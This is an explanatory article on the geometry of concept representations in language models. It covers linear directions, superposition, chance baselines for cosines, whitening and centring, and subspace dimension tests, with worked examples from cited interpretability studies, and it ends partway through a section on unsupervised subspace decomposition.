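# The geometry of concepts in language models: clusters, near-orthogonal subspaces and the regions between them

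## The picture and the separate claims inside it

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It turns each piece into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The geometry of concepts is the study of which texts have points near one another, which directions they differ along, and how much of the space is unused. In a common picture, related concepts lie close together, each family of concepts varies in a few dimensions of its own, unrelated families point in nearly perpendicular directions, and the space between families is almost empty. This picture is drawn from several lines of work and has no canonical statement, and some of its claims could be true while others are false.

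### From a sentence to a point in space

A model given the sentence "The train to Lyon leaves on Tuesday" first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. We assume here that each of the seven words is one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a fixed table holds one row of 4,096 numbers for each of about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The row for "Tuesday" is the same in every sentence. The model copies this row as a starting vector and passes it through 32 successive layers of computation, each of which adds its output to the vector. Attention heads, which are one part of each layer, bring in information from earlier tokens, so after a few layers the vector at "Tuesday" may also carry information about trains and Lyon.

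*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original table row and the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. The seven-word sentence therefore yields 7 × 32 = 224 activations, or 917,504 numbers.

Those numbers mean little individually. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers compare directions instead, usually with the cosine, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A subspace is the set of all vectors made by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. One direction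 gives a line through the origin, two give a plane, and six give a six-dimensional subspace of the full 4,096-dimensional space.

### Concepts as directions

A feature direction is a direction that stands for one property of the text, such as "this token names a weekday". The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store properties in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives a plain wording, which it traces to a 2022 paper, that neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the same idea as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation and each c is the vector for one concept. At "Tuesday", the sum might contain a weekday vector, a travel vector and a vector for a sentence about to end.

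*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition for concepts with two values. Such a concept has a linear encoding if, for every pair of inputs that differ only in that concept, the difference between their vectors is a positive multiple of the same unit vector. "King" minus "queen" should then be parallel to "man" minus "woman".

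The hypothesis is weaker than readers often assume. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that it does not imply that concepts split cleanly into unique orthogonal directions, because a model may store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly (superposition). The hypothesis also doesn't specify whether all features are directions or only some. Lee and colleagues cite counterexamples to the claim that all are. They argue that the claim that some are is almost impossible to refute, since anyone can reply that a counterexample was never among the features the claim covered. They would limit each claim to one model, one location inside it, one feature and one dataset. Their survey describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues that shows how much the choice of feature matters. In a model trained on records of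 the board game Othello, linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but the same kind of probe distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy.

Two techniques rely on the hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where the f's are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the a's are zero. Steering means altering activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. Researchers usually do this by adding a multiple of a feature direction, so that x becomes x + αf.

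### The four claims

The everyday step from directions to clusters goes roughly as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it: different cats activate many of the same features, furriness and pointed ears among them, so their activations end up near one another and form a cat region. The full picture needs more than that. For two families, say weekdays and cities, it amounts to this:

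- (a) Closeness: activations at weekday names lie nearer to one another, by distance or by cosine, than to activations at city names.
- (b) Few dimensions: once one subtracts the family's average, a small number of directions account for most of the remaining variation among weekdays, and likewise among cities.
- (c) Near-orthogonality: the directions in which weekdays differ from one another have cosines close to zero with the directions in which cities differ, where "close" means close by the standard of chance in a space of that size.
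- (d) A gap: real text rarely produces activations between the two families, so that even the best path from one to the other crosses a stretch of significantly lower density.

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating the whole picture in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They ran abstracts from six scientific fields through 11 models. Within a field, about 90% of the variance often fitted into fewer than 10% of the dimensions, though 10% is still about 400 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, flat boundaries separated all 15 pairs of fields without error. Saglam and colleagues also describe the fields' subspaces as nearly orthogonal by the top layers.

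Perfect separation is good evidence that the activations encode an abstract's field, but it is no evidence of a gap between fields. If points fill a square evenly, with the left half labeled "physics" and the right half "biology", a straight line sorts every point correctly even though the points are equally dense everywhere. Saglam and colleagues also removed abstracts that belonged to more than one field, to keep the categories clear, and those were the most likely to fall between fields.

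Clusters can also be separate without lying in orthogonal subspaces. For example, two thin clouds of points in a room might each stretch a metre from east to west, one near the floor and the other two metres above it. Each cloud is essentially one-dimensional and nothing lies between them, but both vary in the same direction, so the cosine between their directions is 1.

If the points are spread evenly over the floor, with east–west position showing how formal a text is and north–south position showing how cheerful it is, the two directions are perpendicular but there are no clumps, because texts come in every combination of the two. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the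 next word in near-orthogonal subspaces. Here too, one activation carries both, so there are no separate groups of "line" texts and "word" texts with a gap between them.

Clusters can have no gap between them. For example, two equally large groups of points could each follow a bell curve along a line, with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart. Each group is concentrated around its own centre, and a cut at the midpoint assigns 84% of the points to the right group. But the combined density is 0.226 at each centre and 0.242 at the midpoint, so the points are most crowded halfway between the two centres.

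Low dimension is just as detachable: two round balls, far apart, have closeness and a gap while varying equally in all 4,096 directions.

The claims also rest on different assumptions about measurement. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) ask which properties survive a change of coordinates, such as stretching the space along one axis. Any invertible linear change preserves the exact dimension of a subspace. It also preserves a density valley, because it multiplies the density everywhere by the same factor. But it can change angles and distances, and it can change the share of the variance that a few directions account for, since stretching the space along one axis inflates the variance along that axis. The claims about closeness, few dimensions (in the sense of explained variance) and near-orthogonality therefore depend on the ordinary dot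 product being the right measure, while the claim about a gap does not. Jiang and colleagues observe that the standard training objective does not single out the ordinary dot product, although they argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, tends to favour it.

### Three objects that go by one name

"Embedding space" can mean at least three things. Elhage and colleagues complain that people often call residual stream vectors "embeddings" as well, which adds to the confusion.

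One object is the embedding table, the 128,000 fixed rows from which the model starts. These rows don't depend on context, so "bank" has the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests tables of this kind token by token and, for a number of tokens, rejects the assumption that the points around them form a smooth surface of few dimensions. That result is about the table, and *Curved Inference* (2025) points out that it is an open question whether such irregularities persist once the layers have mixed in context.

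The dictionary of feature directions is different from the activations themselves. Researchers obtain it by training an SAE, and its contents depend partly on choices they make, such as how many entries to allow. It lists directions but not which of them occur together. Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular entries. The activations form an L if each text uses only one entry at a time, and fill a square if texts combine them freely. The dictionary is the same in both cases, so neither clusters nor right angles among its entries establish that the activations form clusters.

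Claims (a), (b) and (d) are about the cloud of activations that a model produces on real text. The shape of that cloud depends on the text, the tokens and the layer. Saglam and colleagues took one activation per abstract at each layer they examined, just before the model would begin to write. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) used 100 million activations for each fit, drawn from a large mixed collection of text. A gap in one of those clouds may not exist in the other. Lee and colleagues note that the existing theory of why linear structure arises covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

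Two vectors from the same layer can be different kinds of object. A steering vector is a displacement added to an activation, while a probe measures an activation by multiplying it. Yao and colleagues show that the two transform differently when coordinates are rescaled. Doubling the scale of the first coordinate doubles the first entry of the steering vector and halves the first entry of the probe. Both are lists of 4,096 numbers, so it is easy to compute a cosine between them, but the cosine has no meaning until someone chooses a geometry. On this account, findings about different objects may all be correct without supporting one another.

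### Directions, subspaces or regions

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model computes by examining its internals, and the right unit of analysis depends on the geometry. If concepts are single directions, an SAE dictionary is the right inventory and adding a vector is the right way to intervene. If a family of concepts occupies its own subspace, the subspace is the better unit. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) likens subspaces to variables in a program, each of which can take several values. *Talking Heads* provides some evidence that models work this way, finding that two language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces from which later layers read them. If activations form separate regions, it would make sense to identify which region an activation is in before considering directions.

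Gurnee and colleagues' study of character counts shows how hard it can be to tell these claims apart. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters in the current line of text. The averages traced a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Ten dictionary features describe the same curve in pieces. Changing the activation inside the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where the model broke the line. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the averages don't lie along a straight line. So a direction that predicts a quantity well may still be a poor description of how the model stores it.

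Shafran and colleagues argue for regions. They model the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as a mixture of thousands of local clouds, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. An activation then splits into the centre of its region and an offset from that centre. To steer, they move the activation part of the way towards a centre μ, so that x becomes (1 − α)x + αμ. In their tests, annotators could interpret parts that made up 96% of an activation by size, compared with 29% for SAEs, though the two methods had different labelling procedures, so the figures are not fully comparable. The median steering score roughly doubled on Gemma and rose by about a third on Llama, except at one Llama layer. Prompting the model with the concept still did better than either method.

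Interventions on Gemma tested whether particular information sits in the region centres or in the offsets. For facts about an entity, such as its continent, country or language, using only the centres worked as well as using both. For a task in which the model has to keep track of a position among multiple-choice answers, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the offsets.

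## Near-orthogonal directions and what chance predicts

Claim (c), that unrelated families vary in nearly perpendicular directions, is the easiest to confirm by accident, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, even two drawn at random. A small cosine is therefore weak evidence for the claim until it is compared with what chance predicts.

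### Random directions

If u is a fixed unit vector in d dimensions and v is a random one, with every direction equally likely, we can rotate the space so that u lies along the first axis without changing the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is then the first coordinate of v. Its mean is 0 because v and −v are equally likely. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and by symmetry have the same average, so that average is 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B.

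Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the angles between random vectors approach a bell curve around 90° as the dimension grows. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031, which is within 1.8° of a right angle. They also derived the distribution of the largest cosine among n random vectors in d dimensions. Its leading term is √(4 ln n / d), which gives 0.106 for 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and their correction terms reduce this to about 0.10. The closest of the five billion pairs is therefore about 84° apart.

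The threshold for treating a cosine as larger than chance depends on how the pair was found. A cosine of 0.05 would be surprising between two directions chosen in advance, but chance alone gives about 0.07 for the best match to one direction in a dictionary of 100,000 others. A cosine of 0.01 between a weekday direction and a city direction is what we would expect if training had not arranged them.

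By the same mathematics, more than 10¹⁸ random directions fit into 4,096 dimensions if a model can tolerate cosines of up to 0.2 between them.

### Why features can share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network might use that room. They trained very small networks to compress a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers and then recover the list. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W, with one column Wᵢ per feature, compresses the list to h = Wx. The network then computes x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Before the ReLU, the recovered value of feature i is

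|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ, with the sum running over all j other than i.

The sum is the interference, meaning whatever other active features add because their directions overlap with Wᵢ.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When they were always active, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

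The pentagon shows why this works when one feature is active and how it can fail when two are. Vectors to neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and one feature is active with value 1. Its two neighbours then get a value of 0.31 and the two far corners get −0.81. An offset of −0.31 cancels the first error and the ReLU removes the second, so only the true feature is left. Its value of 0.69 is too small, but the network can correct this by lengthening its vectors. Now suppose two features are active whose corners have one other corner between them. Each gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the offset and ReLU reduce to zero. The inactive feature between them gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which stays positive after the offset, so the network outputs only the inactive feature.

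Such errors are affordable if they are rare. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, a given pair is active together in only 0.25% of inputs, whereas a network that drops a feature makes an error every time that feature occurs. The ReLU is essential to this trade. Elhage and colleagues show that without it the loss contains a penalty of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² for each overlapping pair, regardless of sign, and that storing more features than dimensions never pays. With it, negative overlaps cost nothing as long as one feature is active at a time. (How real networks might suppress interference from one layer to the next is a question for the section on boundaries.)

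A ReLU in the readout may not be necessary to store many features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, finds that the number of storable features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons when the next layer has to read each one linearly. This result concerns what is possible in principle, not what training produces.

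There is some evidence that real activations are sparse in the required sense. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) wrote the token embeddings of several small models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families as sums of dictionary directions, and estimated how many directions it took to represent a typical vector. The estimates were much lower than for random Gaussian vectors. The same was true of every layer in four BERT models, with the first and last layers the sparsest. These models are tiny by current standards, and the test measures how many features are active at once but not the angles between their directions.

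### What correlated features do

In the simplest toy models, features occur independently, but real features often occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do. Elhage and colleagues also tested this case by giving a network ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, where the features in each set always appeared together. The network made the ten directions within each set nearly perpendicular. Ten perpendicular directions fill ten dimensions, so each set occupied the whole space, and all the interference was between unrelated features in different sets. This fits badly with the common picture, in which unrelated features are the ones at right angles.

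This makes sense as a way to avoid errors, since interference only does harm when both features are active, and correlated features are the ones active together. When the space was too small for this arrangement, the network put correlated features side by side. With even less capacity, it merged them into a single direction halfway between the two. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

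In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) got a result much closer to the common picture by using real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding stop-words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the same kind of small network to compress and recover these lists. The words are the features, so the true features are known, which is never the case in a language model.

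With only 200 dimensions, the word directions formed visible groups, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The groups faded at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. The groups form because interference can help. If "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, the presence of "December" raises the recovered value of "Christmas", which is usually correct. The clearest example is words connected with the Beatles. The network could hardly recover "Beatles" from a list containing only that word, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the validation samples that contained it.

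Weight decay favors having words share directions because sharing reduces the total squared length of their vectors. To recover 10,000 words separately, each word needs a vector of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If the network instead keeps only the 200 directions along which the word lists vary most, as principal component analysis does, the squared lengths add up to 200. This works when a few directions capture most of the variation, which Prieto and colleagues argue is roughly true of text. In the earlier toy data with correlated pairs, every direction carried a substantial share of the variance, so compressing the data this way made the two members of each pair indistinguishable.

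Whether related concepts end up aligned or perpendicular depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a twelve-feature version of the experiment, where each feature was most correlated with its neighbours on a circle, the network reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, arranged the features in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and made them all perpendicular when it had twelve. The arrangement may also depend on whether one counts co-occurrence by article or by token. Month names are correlated by article because they appear together, but mutually exclusive by token because a single token names at most one month. A language model has to deal with both patterns, and neither toy model shows which matters more.

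Correlations in the data seem to determine which features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the cosines between class directions in ten small networks trained from different random starting points. With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the patterns of cosines from two networks had a correlation of 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.26 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.88 under what the paper calls global correlation. A pattern of overlap that recurs across training runs is therefore more likely to come from the data than from chance.

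Shared context can also make two directions look more alike than their meanings warrant. In vision models, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds very similar directions for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" in photographs of celebrities, where the three often appear together. The paper proposes a penalty that pushes concept directions apart, but warns that too strong a penalty will probably produce random perpendicular directions that no longer track their concepts.

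### A theorem about unrelated concepts

Jiang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect right angles between concept directions. In their model of language, hidden yes-or-no concepts C₁, …, Cₘ underlie every text. Each combination of values corresponds to a different next token, so "king" and "queen" might differ in one concept and agree on the rest. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some concepts (royalty) and leaves others unknown (gender). The language model assigns a vector f to each context and a vector g to each token, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(f·g).

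The concepts may depend on one another, and a graph records these dependencies by joining directly related concepts with a line. Jiang and colleagues call two concepts unrelated if they are separated in this graph. Their theorem assumes that every combination of concepts has some chance of occurring and that the model has learned the relevant probabilities exactly. Under these assumptions, if Cᵢ and Cⱼ are separated, the difference between two token vectors that disagree only on Cᵢ is perpendicular to the change in the context vector when the context reveals Cⱼ. If each concept also has the same direction among contexts as among tokens, the token directions for Cᵢ and Cⱼ are perpendicular.

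Let g₁ and g₀ be the vectors for "queen" and "king". The model's log-odds for "queen" over "king" in a context with vector f are f·(g₁ − g₀). If learning Cⱼ changes the context vector from f to f′ but not these log-odds, then f·(g₁ − g₀) = f′·(g₁ − g₀), so (f′ − f)·(g₁ − g₀) = 0.

But in this model the odds stay the same even when the two concepts are related. Suppose there are only two concepts and they usually agree. Both are true with probability 0.4, both are false with probability 0.4, and each mixed case has probability 0.1. Compare the token for "both true" with the token for "only the second true". With no information, the odds are 0.4 to 0.1, or 4 to 1. Once the context shows that the second concept is true, they are 0.8 to 0.2, which is still 4 to 1. The second concept is true for both tokens, so learning that it is true doesn't change the odds between them. The argument for right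 angles therefore doesn't need the assumption that the concepts are separated.

That agrees with Jiang and colleagues' simulations, where the learned directions were nearly perpendicular regardless of the dependencies between concepts, given enough dimensions. The theorem can't explain a difference between related and unrelated concepts, since it predicts right angles for both. Jiang and colleagues warn that its conditions can fail in real language models, because distinct combinations of concepts may not have distinct tokens, and a concept's direction among contexts may not match its direction among tokens. Real models also have far fewer dimensions than concepts, and the toy models of superposition predict overlap in that case.

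### Which inner product

All of these results assume the ordinary dot product, although the training objective doesn't single it out. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that the model's probabilities depend only on the products f·g between context and token vectors. If we multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse of A's transpose, these products and the model's predictions stay the same, but the angles between token vectors can change a lot. For example, if A sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) in two dimensions, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71.

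Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as language and gender can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one under which all such pairs are perpendicular. To find one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one separable concept says little about another. With one further choice, for which they say they have no principle, this leads to the formula

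⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. Using it amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space until the token vectors vary equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products.

Whitening has practical support. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a dictionary trained on a language model's token vectors gave no meaningful features without it. In vision models, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses whitening to avoid false positives. In one illustration, a single dominant direction produces a high score for linear structure that isn't there, and whitening lowers the score to 0.509.

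However, whitening is a poor way to test claims about right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, repeated experiments on Gemma-2B from a follow-up to Park and colleagues' paper, but with deliberately bad inputs. After whitening, words for joy were roughly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same right angles. The animal categories also gave them when the researchers replaced the trained token vectors with random ones. The critique argues that if a vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening could make every word perpendicular to every other, whatever the words meant. Real vocabularies are larger, but in thousands of dimensions most pairs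 of random vectors are nearly perpendicular by chance.

The objection is strong against using right angles as evidence, but weaker against the finding that "queen" minus "king" is roughly parallel to "woman" minus "man". Whitening doesn't make arbitrary pairs of differences parallel. The critique also applies to claims about hierarchies of concepts, which come up in the next section.

### Shared means and large coordinates

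Raw cosines can fail in the opposite direction and make everything look related. If activations have a large component in common, they all point roughly the same way, which is the simplest form of anisotropy. Take three activations in five dimensions:

| Token | Activation | After subtracting (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | (10, 2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 1, 0) |
| Friday | (10, 2, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 2, 0, −1, 0) |
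| Lyon | (10, 0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2, 0, 1) |

The first coordinate is the same for every token, the second marks weekdays, the third marks cities, and the last two capture features specific to individual words. Before centring, the cosine between "Tuesday" and "Friday" is 103/105 = 0.98 and the cosine between "Tuesday" and "Lyon" is 100/105 = 0.95. If the average activation over a broad sample of text is (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), subtracting it changes these cosines to 0.6 and 0. Centring therefore widens the gap between the related and unrelated pairs from about 0.03 to 0.6.

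The choice of average to subtract matters. If the sample contains only weekdays and cities, in equal numbers, and the quirks cancel out, the average is (10, 1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting it gives "Tuesday" and "Lyon" a cosine of −0.67, and "Tuesday" and "Friday" a cosine of 0.33. The two families look like opposites only because the average lies halfway between them. Researchers who subtract the average of just the few categories they are studying can't distinguish right angles from this kind of artefact.

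Another reason to centre token vectors is that their origin is arbitrary. Park and colleagues note that adding the same vector to every token vector changes every token's score by the same amount, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Raw cosines are therefore also arbitrary, because they depend on where the origin is.

A few very large coordinates have a similar effect. Suppose one coordinate out of 4,096 equals 100 for every token and the other 4,095 are random, each either 1 or −1. Two such vectors have a cosine of about 10,000/14,095 = 0.71, although their other coordinates are unrelated. Centring fixes this, but not if the large coordinate is 100 for half the tokens and −100 for the other half. Its mean is then zero, so centring leaves it unchanged, and the cosine is about 0.71 when the signs match and −0.71 when they differ. A researcher can drop the coordinate or scale it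 down, but that is again a choice of inner product.

Unequal variance also changes the chance baseline, because the figure 1/√d assumes that all directions are equally likely. For centred random vectors with an uneven spread, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly 1/√k, where k, the effective number of dimensions, is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose that 90% of the variance is spread evenly over 400 of 4,096 dimensions, in line with the concentration that Saglam and colleagues often found within a scientific field, and the rest evenly over the others. Then k is about 490 and the standard deviation is about 0.045, nearly three times the 1/√d figure. A cosine of 0.05 is then about 1.1 standard deviations from zero, rather than the 3.2 that 1/√d implies.

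Running the same analysis on random data with the same covariance as the real activations addresses several of these problems at once. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) uses this control in a study of whitened embeddings. In one example, 5,000 points are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in 768 dimensions. Whitening them with their own covariance reduces the standard deviation of their distances from the centre from 0.707 to 0.649. The points have nothing to do with language, but an analyst without the control could mistake this shrinkage for a property of the model.

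### The contrast

Related concepts should be more aligned than expected by chance, and unrelated concepts should be at the chance level, when both are measured with the same centring, inner product and baseline. The alignment of related concepts is the more informative result because it is unlikely to arise by chance, whereas right angles between unrelated concepts are equally consistent with training having arranged them and with training having had no effect on them.

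Jiang and colleagues computed difference vectors in Llama-2 for many word pairs under each of 27 concepts, including male to female and several translations between languages. Differences for the same concept were clearly aligned on average, and differences for distinct concepts were almost perpendicular. The alignment is good evidence that a concept such as gender has a shared direction across words. It is weaker evidence about families such as the days of the week, because "Tuesday" and "Friday" are two members of a category, not two examples of the same change.

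Cosines between unrelated concepts would also be informative if they were smaller than chance predicts, because that would suggest that training had actively separated the concepts. Showing this takes many pairs, since a cosine of 0.002 is ordinary for a single random pair. Twenty-seven concepts form 351 pairs, which is enough to estimate the typical size of a cosine to within about 4% if the pairs are roughly independent. A typical size of half the covariance-matched baseline would be evidence of active separation. If the typical size equaled the baseline, the number of dimensions would be enough to explain the near-right angles between weekdays and cities.

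## Whether a family of concepts has a subspace of its own

The seven weekdays differ from one another in more than one way, so a single direction can't describe the family. Under claims (b) and (c), weekdays should therefore vary within a small subspace that is nearly orthogonal to the one in which cities vary. Some near-orthogonality is expected by chance, but much less between random subspaces than between random directions.

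### Angles between subspaces

A linear subspace passes through the origin. An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted by a fixed vector, so it need not pass through the origin. A family's activations usually centre on a point far from the origin, so an affine subspace describes them better. It is defined by the family's average and the directions in which members differ from that average. If a researcher doesn't subtract the average, it counts as an extra direction, which two families can then seem to share.

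A low dimension can also result from having few points. Any seven points fit into a six-dimensional affine subspace, just as any three points fit into a plane. If a researcher averages the activations for each day of the week, the seven averages will therefore need at most six dimensions, however the model represents the days. It would be informative if the averages needed only two, or if thousands of separate activations for those days needed only six.

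Principal angles measure how far two subspaces are from sharing directions. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from their own subspace. Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles. If the columns of matrices A and B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the angles. A floor and a wall have principal angles of 0° and 90°, because they share the line where they meet. Two subspaces are orthogonal only if all their principal angles are 90°, which is impossible for two planes in three-dimensional space.

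For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, AᵀB has 64 × 64 entries. Each is the cosine between two random directions, so its square averages 1/4,096 and the squares add up to about 1. Dividing that sum by the number of angles, 64, gives a mean squared cosine of about 1/64, or k/d for k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. The smallest angle is well below the typical one because it is the angle between the closest pair of vectors, one from each subspace. For large k and d, its cosine approaches 2√((k/d)(1 − k/d)), which is about 0.25 here, for an angle of about 76°.

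| Dimensions of each subspace (out of 4,096) | Mean squared cosine by chance | Smallest principal angle by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0015 | 86° |
| 64 | 0.016 | 76° |
| 400 | 0.098 | 54° |

These figures assume that all directions are equally likely. With the uneven variance in the last section's example, where 4,096 dimensions behave like about 490, the mean squared cosine for 64-dimensional subspaces rises to roughly 0.13.

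The number of dimensions also limits how many families can have a subspace of their own. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 64 exactly orthogonal subspaces of 64 dimensions each, or ten of 400 dimensions each. A language model deals with far more than 64 families of concepts, so most of their subspaces would have to overlap with others or have very few dimensions.

### How many dimensions a topic fills

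Saglam and colleagues counted principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance each captures, and often found 90% of a field's variance in under 10% of the dimensions. The number of components needed was smallest in the early layers of Mistral-24B, Gemma 2-2B and GPT-2, and in the intermediate layers of the Llama models. Every field's activations still had some variance in every direction. Saglam and colleagues suggest that the directions with less variance may carry finer content, such as whether a physics abstract concerns fluids.

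A low dimension count doesn't show that a field has a subspace of its own. If physics and biology abstracts each concentrate in 400 dimensions, these could be the same 400. Pooling all six fields would help settle this. The pool would need about 2,400 dimensions to reach 90% of the variance if the fields occupied orthogonal 400-dimensional subspaces, but only about 400 if they shared one. Saglam and colleagues base their claim of near-orthogonality on how well a classifier separated the fields, and leave "axis-orthogonality tests" for future work.

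The classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The penalty for errors was so high that the classifier would accept one only if no flat boundary separated the groups perfectly. A pair of fields counted as separable if the classifier made no errors.

This test is easy to pass in high dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 4,097 points in general position in any way, even if the labels are random. At 8,194 points, the chance that a boundary can perfectly separate random labels is still one half, and it falls quickly after that. Saglam and colleagues therefore dropped economics and quantitative finance, which each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts. The remaining fields had up to 20,000 each, so the larger pairs had far more points than a boundary could be expected to separate with random labels.

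But fields aren't random labels. They differ in vocabulary and style, and extra dimensions give a classifier more small differences to add up. The number of separable pairs rose almost in step with the number of dimensions:

| Model | Dimensions | Separable pairs, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 2,304 | 13 |
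| Llama 3.2-3B | 3,072 | 14 |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4,096 | 15 |
| Mistral-24B | 5,120 | 15 |

Models with more dimensions are mostly better models too, so the table doesn't show which of the two matters. GPT-J, from 2021, matches the more recent Mistral-7B, which has the same number of dimensions. This hints that the number of dimensions explains much of the difference between models. Repeating the test with Llama's activations projected onto 1,024 random directions would be more decisive. Even GPT-2 Medium reached an average accuracy of 97.5%, so every model encodes the fields, and the count of separable pairs depends on the few abstracts that are hardest to classify.

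Two further experiments tested what affects separability. When the researchers masked words, starting with the rarest, computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a threshold of 10%. Other closely related pairs kept high accuracy up to 50–60%, so a few technical terms can't account for the difference between the subjects in those pairs. The researchers also gave models identical questions with and without an added sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. The two sets were perfectly separable in nearly all cases even though their subject matter was the same, so separability alone doesn't show that two sets of text belong to different families of concepts.

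### Splitting the space into independent blocks

Another approach is to look for subspaces without naming the families first. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, by Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn, starts from a guess about which features share dimensions. "The subject is Alice" and "the subject is Bob" can't both be true, so their directions can overlap without causing errors. Features that vary independently often occur together, so their directions should be perpendicular.

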